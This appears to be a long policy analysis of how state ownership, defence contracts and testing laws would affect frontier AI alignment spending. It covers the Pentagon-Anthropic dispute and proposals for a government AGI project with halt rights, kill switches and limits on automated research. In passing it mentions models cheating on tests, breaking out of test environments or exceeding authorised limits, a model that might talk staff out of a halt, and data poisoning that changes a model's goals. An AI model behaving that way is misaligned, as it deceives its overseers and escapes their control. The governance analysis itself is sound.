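In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared publicly and privately owned American facilities subject to the same environmental laws. They covered more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals under the Clean Air Act and about 4,200 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act, and used regression models to control for other differences between the facilities.

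Public power plants and hospitals were 9% more likely than private ones to be breaking clean-air rules and 20% more likely to have committed a high-priority violation. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations than private ones and were 29% more likely to break monitoring rules. Regulators were also about 20% less likely to fine a public plant or hospital that broke the law than a private one.

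Konisky and Teodoro think the reasons are financial and political. A city that owns a waterworks has to persuade voters to pay for improvements through higher bills or taxes. If the regulator threatens it, the city can appeal to politicians, and the public pays any fine. A private firm has less protection and more reason to comply.

The differences are modest. If 100 in every 1,000 private plants broke the clean-air rules, about 109 in every 1,000 public plants would. Most of the public owners were local, and a town's waterworks has little in common with a federal AI project staffed by some of the world's best-paid engineers. The regulator's reluctance probably does apply to AI. CAISI would find it harder to hold back a model that belonged to the Pentagon than one that belonged to OpenAI, particularly if the defence secretary had promised the president a result. The monitoring violations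 are relevant too, because outsiders would depend on the project's own records to know whether it was safe.

Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) examines whether a change of ownership affected safety at American nuclear reactors. When states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power companies. Some officials feared that the buyers would neglect safety to make money. Hausman compared the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change over the same period at those that were not, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes the effect of anything that improved safety at all reactors, such as better equipment. Her safety measures included unplanned shutdowns, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation.

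Safety did not get worse after the reactors were sold, and on some measures it improved. One likely reason is that the new owners earned money only when the reactors ran. A regulated utility could usually pass its costs on to customers, while an independent company lost revenue when it had to shut down a reactor.

Most of the sellers in the reactor sales were already shareholder-owned companies whose prices the state controlled, although people sometimes cite the sales as a case of privatisation. Hausman's result therefore compares two kinds of private incentive. It is evidence against the claim that a stronger profit motive must harm safety, but only weak evidence on whether a government would do better. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can order a reactor to close, also regulated both sets of owners. No reactor in the study melted down, so we can't tell from it how the sales affected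 the risk of the rarest and worst accidents.

Frontier AI has no such commission. Developers also used to face no commercial penalty for misalignment, because a company could sell a model that cheated on its tests as long as customers found it useful. That has begun to change. In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, so it cannot sell the model to the public. If misalignment keeps blocking releases, private developers will have a reason to fund alignment that a state project without customers would lack.

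### The break-even share

A state project need not match a private developer's safety share to do as much alignment work, because it might have more researchers or more time. Let *s* be the private share, *k* the state project's research labour as a multiple of the private developer's, and *t* the time it has as a multiple of the private developer's. The two do equal amounts of alignment work when the state project's share is

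s ÷ (k × t)

Suppose that the private share is 10%, a round number that the companies' statements neither confirm nor rule out. A state project with one and a half times the labour and half the time must spend

0.10 ÷ (1.5 × 0.5) = 13.3%

The extra staff do not make up for the lost months, so it has to spend a larger share just to stand still.

The table applies the formula to three cases. Each starts with three American companies of equal size. Every company has a safety share of 10% and 14 months to work in, like the company in the earlier example about leads.

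- In a merger with a safety mandate, the government combines the companies and a third of the staff leave, so *k* is 2. The project uses five months of its lead over China for safety work, and has 17 months against the company's 14, so *t* is about 1.2.
- In a merger to win a race, half the staff leave because of tighter security rules or objections to military work, so *k* is 1.5. The project reaches the same level of capability in half the time.
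- Under soft nationalisation, the companies stay separate, so *k* is 1. A licensing rule holds each of them back by six weeks, which makes *t* about 1.1.

| Case | *k* | *t* | Share needed to match one company | Share needed to match all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger with a safety mandate | 2 | 1.2 | 4.2% | 12.5% |
| Merger to win a race | 1.5 | 0.5 | 13.3% | 40% |
| Soft nationalisation | 1 | 1.1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |

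Of the two mergers, the race project needs to spend 3.2 times as large a share on alignment as the mandated one. The difference in time accounts for a factor of 2.4, and the difference in labour for a factor of 1.3.

Time would count for even more if computing power were scarce. Under Greenblatt's formula, in which progress depends on labour to the power 0.55, doubling the number of alignment researchers without giving them more chips makes them only about 1.5 times as fast. If the state project had no more compute for alignment than the single company, the break-even share would be

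s ÷ (k × t^1.8)

For the race project this comes to about 24%, against 13.3% in the simple version.

The last column of the table depends on a different assumption, about how much three companies doing alignment research separately would repeat one another's work. If they repeated all of it, the merged project would only have to match one of them. If they repeated none and published everything, it would have to match their total, and both mergers would need three times the share. The truth is somewhere between, depending on how much the companies share their results. This assumption affects the merger figures most in the simple formula, but time affects them more when compute is scarce.

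The comparison also depends on the private baseline. If monitoring and security account for half of what developers call safety spending, the strict share is 5% and every figure in the table falls by half. That would make it much easier for a government to claim an improvement.

All of this assumes that the total amount of alignment work is what matters. If its ratio to other research matters instead, *k* and *t* no longer affect the result, and the state project would have to spend more than 10% on alignment to do better than the companies, however large the project was.

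### Taking the compute from customers

A private developer can take computing power for safety from its capability research or from its paying customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two in an economic model of a laboratory under a regulator. Taking compute from capability research delays more capable models, which gives safety researchers more time but also makes customers wait for better services. Taking it from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. Less is lost by taking it from customers when finishing the development period would greatly improve their services, but if the improvement would be smaller, it is better to take some from capability research as well.

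In Gan's baseline, a company that moved compute from customers to safety research, most of it early, cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. From a starting chance of 25%, the same policy cut it to 14%. Both results were within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cut capability research. Gan chose the starting probabilities, and the size of the reduction depends on an assumed link between safety research and risk. Still, if the model is roughly right, a regulator could get nearly all of the benefit without owning the companies, by making them serve fewer customers for a while.

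A state project that stopped serving customers could go further. Suppose a company uses 40% of its compute for customers and 60% for research, with a tenth of the research compute on alignment. If a government took it over and moved a quarter of the customers' compute to alignment, alignment's share of research compute would rise from 10% to 23% with no cut to capability research, provided the other three-quarters stayed out of research. But an agency that wanted to win a race might be tempted to put all of the customers' compute into capability work, which would give that work about 74% more compute and reduce alignment's share to 6%.

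Some people who want Washington to direct the companies would shift compute toward users rather than alignment. Joel Thayer, an adviser at the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, wrote in Townhall that developers spend less than 40% of their compute on inference by one estimate, and that most of the rest goes into a race to build self-improving AI. He wants the president to broker a second accord under which each developer would use at least 75% of its compute for businesses, researchers and ordinary Americans, with curing cancer as the main public goal. The outside evaluators that companies accepted under the September accord would check compliance.

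Thayer's plan is soft nationalisation in almost pure form. It would reduce research from 60% of compute to 25%, and he does not set aside any of that for alignment. If the companies cut alignment and capability research evenly, they would do alignment work at 42% of the old rate. But capability research would slow by the same proportion, and a given level of capability would take about 2.4 times as long to reach. The two effects cancel out:

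0.42 × 2.4 ≈ 1

If the safety share stayed the same, researchers would have done about as much alignment work by the time a dangerous model arrived as they would have without the plan. They would have had longer to do it, which helps with experiments that have to be run one after another. The plan would make things worse if the companies protected capability research and took most of the cut from alignment. A minimum share for safety research would prevent this, and Gan notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed minimums for both customers and safety.

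Gan also found that committing to a constant safety share before anyone knows how well safety research will work loses little, unless the safety work also speeds up capabilities. This is useful to a government writing a mandate, which will have to choose a share before it has good evidence for one. But the exception covers many alignment methods.

### What a government would probably choose

The government's past spending suggests how close each kind of project would come to the break-even shares. Alignment has received between about 0.2% and 3% of federal spending on AI research, depending on what counts as alignment.

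These numbers probably understate the share a nationalised company would spend on alignment, because the project would inherit the company's alignment staff and habits. A project that took over a developer with a 10% share would start at 10%. If alignment researchers left at twice the rate of everyone else, the share would drop to 7.7%, as in the earlier staffing example. On the figures for the race project, a 7.7% share would produce 58% of the alignment work that a single company would have done, and only 19% of what all three would have done if none of their work overlapped.

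A mandate could reverse this. If Congress required the merged project to spend the 20% that OpenAI once promised, and the project complied, it would do nearly five times as much alignment work as one company and 1.6 times as much as all three combined. A licensing rule that raised each company's share from 10% to 12% would produce a smaller gain, about 1.3 times as much alignment work as before, but wouldn't require the government to run anything.

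Someone deciding whether to support a merger would not know in advance which kind they were going to get. Let *m* be the chance that the mandate holds, and assume that otherwise the project turns into the race version. The merger increases the expected amount of alignment work, compared with one company, when

4.8*m* + 0.58(1 − *m*) > 1

which is true for any *m* above 10%. Compared with all three companies, the figures are 1.6 and 0.19, and *m* has to be above 57%. A supporter who thinks the companies mostly duplicate one another can therefore accept a long shot, while someone who thinks their work adds up should want better than even odds. OpenAI's superalignment team is a poor omen for either of them, because the company that made that promise had also chosen the number, and nobody outside could make it deliver the chips.

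## Can defence contracts and test requirements make developers spend more on safety?

Defence contracts could make AI developers do more alignment research, but the Pentagon's current contracts are too small to have much effect, and its testers do not ask for evidence that would take research to produce. In its biggest dispute with a developer, the Pentagon used its buying power to try to remove the company's limits on military use of its model. A law covering all developers, including those that do not sell to the government, would have more force.

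### From requirement to payment

A safety requirement in a contract works in four steps:

1. Officials write the requirement into the contract.
2. The supplier produces evidence that its system meets the requirement.
3. A tester accepts or rejects the evidence.
4. The government pays or withholds payment.

Whether a contract leads a developer to do alignment research depends mostly on what evidence it requires. If the contract says that a model must be steerable and accepts a description of the training process as evidence, the developer's staff can write one in a week. The contract could instead require the developer to show that the model breaks its instructions no more often when it has no reason to suspect a test than when it does. The developer would then need a way to tell whether the model suspects a test, and might have to change the training if the two rates differed.

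The tester matters too, because a supplier has little reason to produce good evidence if nobody will check it. For a developer that cares only about profit,

most it would spend = profit from the contract × chance that a tester rejects weak evidence

Officials could also pay for the research directly. In 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Setting aside 10% of one agreement for safety research would have provided up to $20 million, about as much as the federal government has spent on alignment since 2023 by the strict count. OpenAI's agreement was for a fixed amount, so the company would have had to pay for any safety work beyond what the contract specified.

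### Who tests military AI now

The Pentagon's strictest review is the one senior officials carry out on autonomous weapons. Its first stage comes before formal development, when engineers can still change the design cheaply. But the review policy does not apply to cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a hacking agent like the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

Under the fiscal 2026 defence act, the Pentagon must tell Congress within 30 days whenever it waives this review, and explain why. But Basumallik and colleagues point out that officials do not have to report extending a waiver beyond its expected duration.

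In 1983 Congress created an office independent of the armed services, under a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to judge weapons in realistic conditions. A major programme normally cannot go into full production until the director has reported on its tests. The director can embarrass a programme with a critical report but cannot veto it. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and to stop using contractors, which he expected to save more than $300 million a year. The office now has half as many people to check testing, although weapons that learn or act on their own need more of it than older ones.

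For fiscal 2027, the House Armed Services Committee has proposed regional test hubs and a central repository of test facilities, including those of universities and nonprofits. These could help academic researchers take part in military testing, but they would not replace the independent staff who decide whether the results are good enough.

Two April 2025 memoranda from the White House budget office require civilian agencies to test "high-impact" AI, which affects people's rights or safety, before using it, and to avoid depending on a single vendor. The rules exempt national security systems. In December 2025 the budget office added that language models sold to agencies must be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies can generally accept evidence such as a model card, a short document describing a model, which most developers already publish. These rules could lead suppliers to improve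 their documentation, but they are unlikely to make them hire alignment researchers.

Congress went further in section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defence act, which requires the Pentagon to assess its AI models in a standard way. The law's text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), lists performance standards, documentation of how developers built a model, testing procedures and compliance with ethical principles. Officials may rely on tests by other agencies, so CAISI's work could count toward the assessment.

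Section 1533 covers evidence and testing but not payment. Congress set no pass mark and no penalty for models that fail. The Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems, and by then developers will have replaced most of the models it uses today.

Section 1513 of the act requires the Pentagon to write security standards for AI systems and apply them to contractors. The standards must cover threats such as insiders and data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of a model's training data. The Pentagon must weigh their benefits against how much they would slow AI development. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) connects such attacks to alignment, because an enemy could use them to change a model's goals and perhaps cause a loss of control. A supplier checking for poisoned data would need some of the methods that researchers use to look for hidden aims. *Five AI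 Policy Wins in the NDAA*, by ARI, an advocacy group that pushed for the provision, argues that the rules will give vendors a market incentive to build security in from the start.

### What happened with cybersecurity

The Pentagon has already tried to raise contractors' security spending through contract requirements. Since the end of 2017 it has required companies that handle sensitive unclassified information to meet 110 security requirements, such as controlling who can log in and encrypting data. At first companies largely vouched for their own compliance. From late 2020 many also had to report a compliance score, from −203 to 110.

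Some of the scores were badly wrong. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that its true score was −142, but it did not correct the figure until June 2023, after receiving a government subpoena. It later paid $4.6 million to settle the case. Low scores were common even among companies that reported them honestly. In a 2022 survey of 300 contractors for CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, 87% had scored below 70.

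The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, under which outside assessors check many of the companies. The Pentagon began adding the scheme to contracts in November 2025, mostly with self-assessment, and planned to start requiring outside certificates more widely a year later. It estimated that about 77,000 companies would need an outside certificate, and that assessment would cost a small company roughly $105,000 every three years. At that price, assessments would cost the companies about $2.7 billion a year in total.

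That estimate leaves out the cost of the security measures, because the Pentagon assumed that contractors had already paid for them. The scheme will therefore certainly raise spending on evidence, and probably on security too, since a company with a score of −142 could not pass without a lot of work. There is no good public measure of the increase in security spending yet.

The history suggests that requirements have little effect unless someone tests for compliance. Alignment would also be harder to certify than cybersecurity. An assessor can check whether a company encrypts its data, but no one has a list of measures that would make a model aligned. An alignment certificate might show only that a developer had followed its own procedures.

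### How much is a $200 million contract worth?

In September 2026 Axios reported, in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, that OpenAI was taking in close to $70 billion a year. Its sources were unnamed, so the number is uncertain. The ceiling on OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon agreement comes to

$200 million ÷ $70 billion ≈ 0.3%

of that. Even this is generous, because a ceiling is not a payment. The Pentagon committed only about $2 million when it signed the agreement, which was due to run for about a year. OpenAI's revenue was then around $10 billion a year, so the same ceiling was worth about 2% of it. The Pentagon's leverage fell by about six-sevenths in little more than a year because the company grew.

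The table applies the spending formula to larger orders. It assumes that half of each contract is profit, which is probably too high. For comparison, a developer that spent $30 billion a year on research (also a guess) would need $300 million to raise safety's share of that spending by one percentage point.

| Yearly contract | Share of $70 billion revenue | Most the developer would spend if testers reject weak evidence 30% of the time | The same, at 90% |
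|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 0.3% | $30 million | $90 million |
| $2 billion | 2.9% | $300 million | $900 million |
| $9.2 billion | 13% | $1.4 billion | $4.1 billion |

A $200 million contract could raise the safety share by about 0.1 percentage points, or 0.3 with much better testers. A $2 billion contract could raise it by one to three points. Tripling the chance of catching weak evidence has the same effect as tripling the contract's value and would cost far less, so the cuts to the testing office look like poor value.

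The last row shows what one developer would receive each year if it got all of the $46 billion that the Pentagon requested for AI infrastructure, spread evenly over five years. In practice, most of the money would go to builders and chipmakers. If a tenth went to AI developers and four of them shared it equally, each would receive $230 million a year, or about 0.3% of a revenue like OpenAI's. The Pentagon may also not get the money. According to a headline carried with Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* in early December, the special budget process for it appeared to hit a dead end.

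A company might accept a costly requirement even if the contract's profit would not justify the expense, because military approval impresses other customers or because it wants access to classified work. It can also use the research it does for one buyer in every model it sells.

Larger orders can also weaken the buyer's bargaining position. A department that runs its planning on one company's model cannot easily reject the next version, so its threat to withhold payment is less credible. To make a safety requirement credible, officials would need at least two usable suppliers, both subject to the same requirement.

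### The Pentagon against Anthropic

Anthropic signed its $200 million agreement in July 2025. It had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later appeals court opinion.

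In January 2026, the month of his memorandum on "imperfect alignment", Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept it. The company refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. The Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's military contracts and barred its other contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

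Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got different answers:

- On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic on the narrower law, which is about the danger that an adversary might sabotage a system. She found the designation to be "unlawful retaliation" for the company's public statements, as Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported. She blocked it permanently.
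- On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon, by two votes to one, on a broader procurement law from 2018. That law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system or introduce unwanted functions, so the majority did not require hostile intent. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the judges distinguished Lin's reasoning instead of rejecting it.

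The Pentagon told the appeals court that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms. Anthropic had already resolved the refusals. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges thought it reasonable to fear deaths if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude after delivery, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

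Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026)). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by the end of November, so its earlier ruling leaves the exclusion in force.

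Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said on television on 20 November that Anthropic's products were "definitely" a risk. He objected that the company would not let the military use them to manage battles or develop weapons. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of news coverage, also cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon had used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. If so, officials were relying on a supplier they had declared too risky.

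The dispute was mostly about who decides how a model is used, not how much research goes into aligning it. Anthropic could have accepted every Pentagon term and kept its alignment staff. But the court counted refusals as a risk, which gave developers a commercial reason to train military models to comply. Research on how a model should refuse an unlawful order now looks less attractive to a company that wants defence work.

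Officials with other priorities could use the same power to promote safety. A model that breaks out of a test environment or deceives its users has unwanted functions, and under the appeals court's reading the Pentagon would not have to prove that the developer meant harm. A defence secretary could try to exclude such a model until its developer explained and fixed the behaviour. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the ruling may let the government use the law against domestic suppliers generally.

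Exclusion is also a stronger threat than the loss of one contract. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic puts its losses in the billions of dollars, though no court has assessed the claim. If the losses are at least $2 billion, they are at least ten times the ceiling of its contract, yet Anthropic did not change its terms. A developer that objected to a safety requirement might also refuse to comply, but it would probably have less reason to, because it would be defending a cost saving rather than a principle that helps it recruit staff.

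### Testing every developer by law

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants Congress to require testing of all frontier developers, whoever their customers are. In June 2026 he proposed that the government should be able to block a model that failed independent tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He compared this to the regulation of cars, aircraft and drugs. Trump's executive order that month asked developers only for voluntary access to their models, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Government Should Be Able To Block New*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) said Amodei's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

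His proposal of 30 November extends the power to block from releases to training. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) summarises its five rules:

1. Developers would assess the risks of training and using models internally, as well as of releasing them.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside testers would carry out compulsory tests.
3. Evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as its employees.
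4. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve later ones.
5. A regulator could stop the training or use of a model if its abilities passed set limits without matching improvements in safeguards.

Compulsory testing would put much more money at stake than a defence contract does. Suppose, as a guess, that a blocked release would cost a large developer $5 billion in profit. Even if testers caught weak evidence only a tenth of the time, the developer would have reason to spend up to $500 million to meet the tests, compared with $30 million for the Pentagon contract. The law would also cover models that a company uses only internally, which a purchasing rule covers only if the government buys them.

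The fifth rule is the most likely to lead to alignment research, because a developer could not train a stronger model until it had better safeguards. The rule's effect would depend largely on what evidence officials accepted, as with China's planned standard for AI agents. If they asked for evidence that nobody can yet produce reliably, they might have to block a model for a long time.

The waiting period would change the safety share more directly. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic exempts safety work from its self-imposed 14-day wait. If Congress included the same exemption in a 90-day rule, a company that trained two new frontier models a year could use its newest model for safety research but not capability research for about half the year. With a 14-day wait, this would be about 8% of the year. Older models would continue capability research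 during the wait, and the company could give them the spare computing power, as OpenAI largely did when it restricted Astra in August. The rule would therefore raise the safety share by less than these figures suggest.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that the regulator would be a single point of failure and that large developers would write the rules to keep smaller ones out. Anthropic does have an interest, since it already meets part of what it wants Congress to impose on its rivals. By contrast, thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that even Anthropic's best practice is "woefully inadequate", so a law modelled on it would require too little.

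Anthropic's own case gives some support to Le Pogam's worry about officials. A federal judge found that the Pentagon had punished the company for its public statements, although the appeals court saw no such motive in the decision it reviewed. An agency that could block training could block a developer for political reasons, or spare one that the president liked. Licensed outside testers, published limits and a right of appeal would reduce this danger but also slow the regulator down, and a block that arrives after training has finished cannot prevent the company from having the model.

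Trump has argued for lighter rules by citing the risk that China will catch up. Amodei answers that stricter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment would preserve the American lead and leave companies room to be careful. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

Supporters of testing may have a better chance of getting it into the annual defence act, which Congress almost always passes. However, the future of the fiscal 2027 act is uncertain after the Democrats' victory, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), which also predicts that the new Congress will examine Pentagon contracting closely. Members of Congress could start by adding a pass mark to section 1533 and barring the Pentagon from paying for a model that fails.

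## What do proposals for a government AGI project say about alignment, and would it hold?

None of five prominent proposals for an AGI project sets a minimum amount of alignment research. In the most careful design, a board could stop training until engineers had shown that the next step was safe, which would force the project to do some alignment research. But a president who believed that China was close could weaken most of that design's rules, often without the public finding out. A minimum share written into law might hold better. The Human Genome Project had a minimum share for ethics research and kept it through a race with a private company.

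### Five proposals

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, made 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The first was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 members approved the report. They wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill the project's orders before almost any others. The recommendation does not mention alignment or give anyone the power to halt the project. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, a journalist's reply, calls the evidence behind the recommendation "threadbare".

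Leopold Aschenbrenner had already predicted something similar in *IV. The Project*, another chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expects the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps through defence contracts, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He is not confident that officials would handle the hard choices about safety well, but he would rather they made those choices than company executives. He suggests that the Senate confirm the key appointments.

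The philosopher William MacAskill proposes that countries share control of an AGI project. His draft treaty, included in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly built a satellite network. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes leaving development to companies whose shares people and governments around the world could buy, while the host government sets safety rules. He offers this partly as an alternative to nationalisation.

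In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how to make a US government AGI project less dangerous if there is one, but takes no position on whether there should be.

| Proposal | Who controls the project | Minimum for alignment | Who can halt it | Plan for when AI does the research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China commission | The executive branch, through contracts | None | Nobody named | None |
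| Aschenbrenner | A US government chain of command | None | The same officials | AI systems do most alignment research |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | The US government, with a board that can refuse permission | None | Technical staff at first, then the board; also the president | Red lines, a limit on speed-up, a list of safety agendas |
| MacAskill | Member countries, with 52% of votes for the US | None | Founding countries, with kill switches | Slow down and put AI researchers on safety |
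| Bostrom | Shareholders and company directors | None | The host government, perhaps also a group of countries | Close contact between officials and the company |

Aschenbrenner gives the most detail on how AI would do alignment research. *IIIc. Superalignment* in Situational Awareness proposes that people first align systems somewhat more capable than themselves, with help from AI assistants that point out errors. Those systems would then work out how to align much more capable ones. He worries that this work might not keep pace with capability research, because capability progress is easier to measure and an international race would add pressure. Without a rule, the share of research devoted to safety could fall just when total research was growing fastest.

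Aschenbrenner imagines officials with ambiguous safety results deciding whether to delay the next training run by three months, while receiving intelligence that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. He wants serious people to make that decision but gives them no rule for it. *Against Aschenbrenner* criticises him for not adequately considering a pause.

MacAskill's proposed voting rules would give the US more control over alignment than they seem to. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. The US has 52% and the eight other founding members have 15% between them, so the nine together have barely enough to pass one. The US could also block any major decision alone. These decisions include choosing the developer, limiting what values the AI may have, and deploying a model, but not setting the alignment budget or starting a training run. The US could decide both of those by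 simple majority with its 52%, unless the members had covered them in the safety policy, which the treaty requires them to agree by two-thirds.

The kill switches would be a stronger check. Every data centre would have them, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access, so an American president could not waive them. Foreign officials inside the project might also notice if it dropped its alignment work. MacAskill admits that the US might not accept this arrangement.

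Bostrom describes a similar device. Each of a group of countries would regularly send coded messages to the data centres, which would shut down if too few arrived. The device is meant to protect foreign investors from an American seizure of the company, so a country might not use it over safety. His model could help anyone trying to measure alignment spending, because listed companies must publish accounts and disclose risks to investors. But he treats disclosure as a drawback of listing and suggests ways to reduce it, including exemptions from the regulator or a listing in Bermuda.

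### The Hastings-Woodhouse design

Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts on AI safety and governance and proposed seven safety features. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders every quarter, whenever a model showed a dangerous ability from a set list, and whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set multiple. When she wrote, OpenAI tested its models at every doubling, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. If effective compute grew a hundredfold, those rules would require six, three and two reports respectively.

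Urgent warnings would travel through a channel like CRITIC, the system American agencies use to alert the president to imminent threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could appeal to a panel that had to resolve the dispute, and could do so through someone else to keep their names secret.

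Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run. The process would work roughly like this:

1. The employee tells a designated colleague, who carries out the halt. That colleague has no contact with the model during the duty period, so that the model cannot talk them out of it.
2. Within an hour, the employee justifies the halt to the project's auditors and risk monitors.
3. If they find the concern credible, it goes to the board and a senior official within several more hours.
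4. The board decides whether to resume. The technical team must first present a safety case.

The president could also order a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse's main precedent for letting junior staff do so is the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the line. She acknowledges that a spy could abuse this power, but thinks requiring senior approval for longer pauses would limit the damage.

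The board would consist of technical experts under civilian leadership, and Congress would give it the legal power to refuse permission. It would vote on each new model before and after the main training, before staff used it inside the project, and before it gained access to more systems or data. Each step would need a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the project should never proceed without a sound safety case, but that nobody may be able to write one in time for very advanced models. She therefore expects pauses and wants the project to plan for them.

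A separate risk monitoring team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each of these steps. It would not choose the safety research or decide whether to go ahead, because people who make those trade-offs may be tempted to bias the estimates. An internal audit team would look for weaknesses in the alignment methods.

The plan for automated research has three parts. The board would approve red lines on how much authority AI systems could have, the project would set a hard limit on how far they could speed up its work, and the safety teams would prepare a list of research agendas and experiments for them to pursue. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a thirtyfold speed-up might require at least thirty times as many hours of human review. This suggests a simple way to set the limit:

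maximum speed-up = reviewers available ÷ reviewers needed at normal speed

A project that needed 50 reviewers at normal speed could go ten times as fast with 500. Hastings-Woodhouse gives no number, and AI assistants might help people review more.

A speed limit that covered only capabilities work could raise the safety share more than anything else in her design. Suppose a project has 900 people on capabilities and 100 on alignment, and AI agents add the equivalent of 9,000 more researchers. If the limit caps capabilities work at three times its human labour, that work can use 2,700 of the 10,000 researcher-equivalents. The other 7,300 could go to alignment, a safety share of 73%. If the same limit also applied to alignment, the share would stay at 10% and most of the agents would go unused.

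Hastings-Woodhouse asks for "significant time and resources" to find out how hard alignment is, and for a separate team on each research agenda, since nobody knows which will work. She doesn't specify what share of labour, computing power or money should go to alignment. The board could refuse to let a model advance, but her list of its powers does not include moving staff or chips to alignment. After a refusal, it would have to rely on the project's leaders to do more alignment research, and they could instead ask for a different board.

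### If the president thinks China is close

With no American rival, a state project could set a single standard for when to pause. But Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that fear of a foreign rival could affect the board's tolerance for risk, "even if inadvertently".

The table tests her main rules against a president who believes that China is three months from AGI.

| Rule | How the president could weaken it | Would outsiders know? |
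|---|---|---|
| Reports on dangerous abilities | Have the project raise the thresholds or run fewer tests | Probably not, because the reports would be secret |
| Staff power to halt training | Let staff request a halt but not order one | Only if someone leaked it |
| Board approval | Replace members or leave seats empty | They would see the dismissals but not the votes |
| Risk monitoring team | Ignore its estimates or reassign its staff | Only if someone leaked it |
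| Limit on speed-up | Persuade the board to raise it, or measure the speed-up generously | Probably not |

Board approval is the hardest rule to evade quietly. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests modelling the appointments on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, with no more than three from one party. If a supermajority meant two-thirds, four of the five would have to agree, so the president would need at least one vote from outside the president's party. But if two seats were empty and the law counted only serving members, two votes would be enough.

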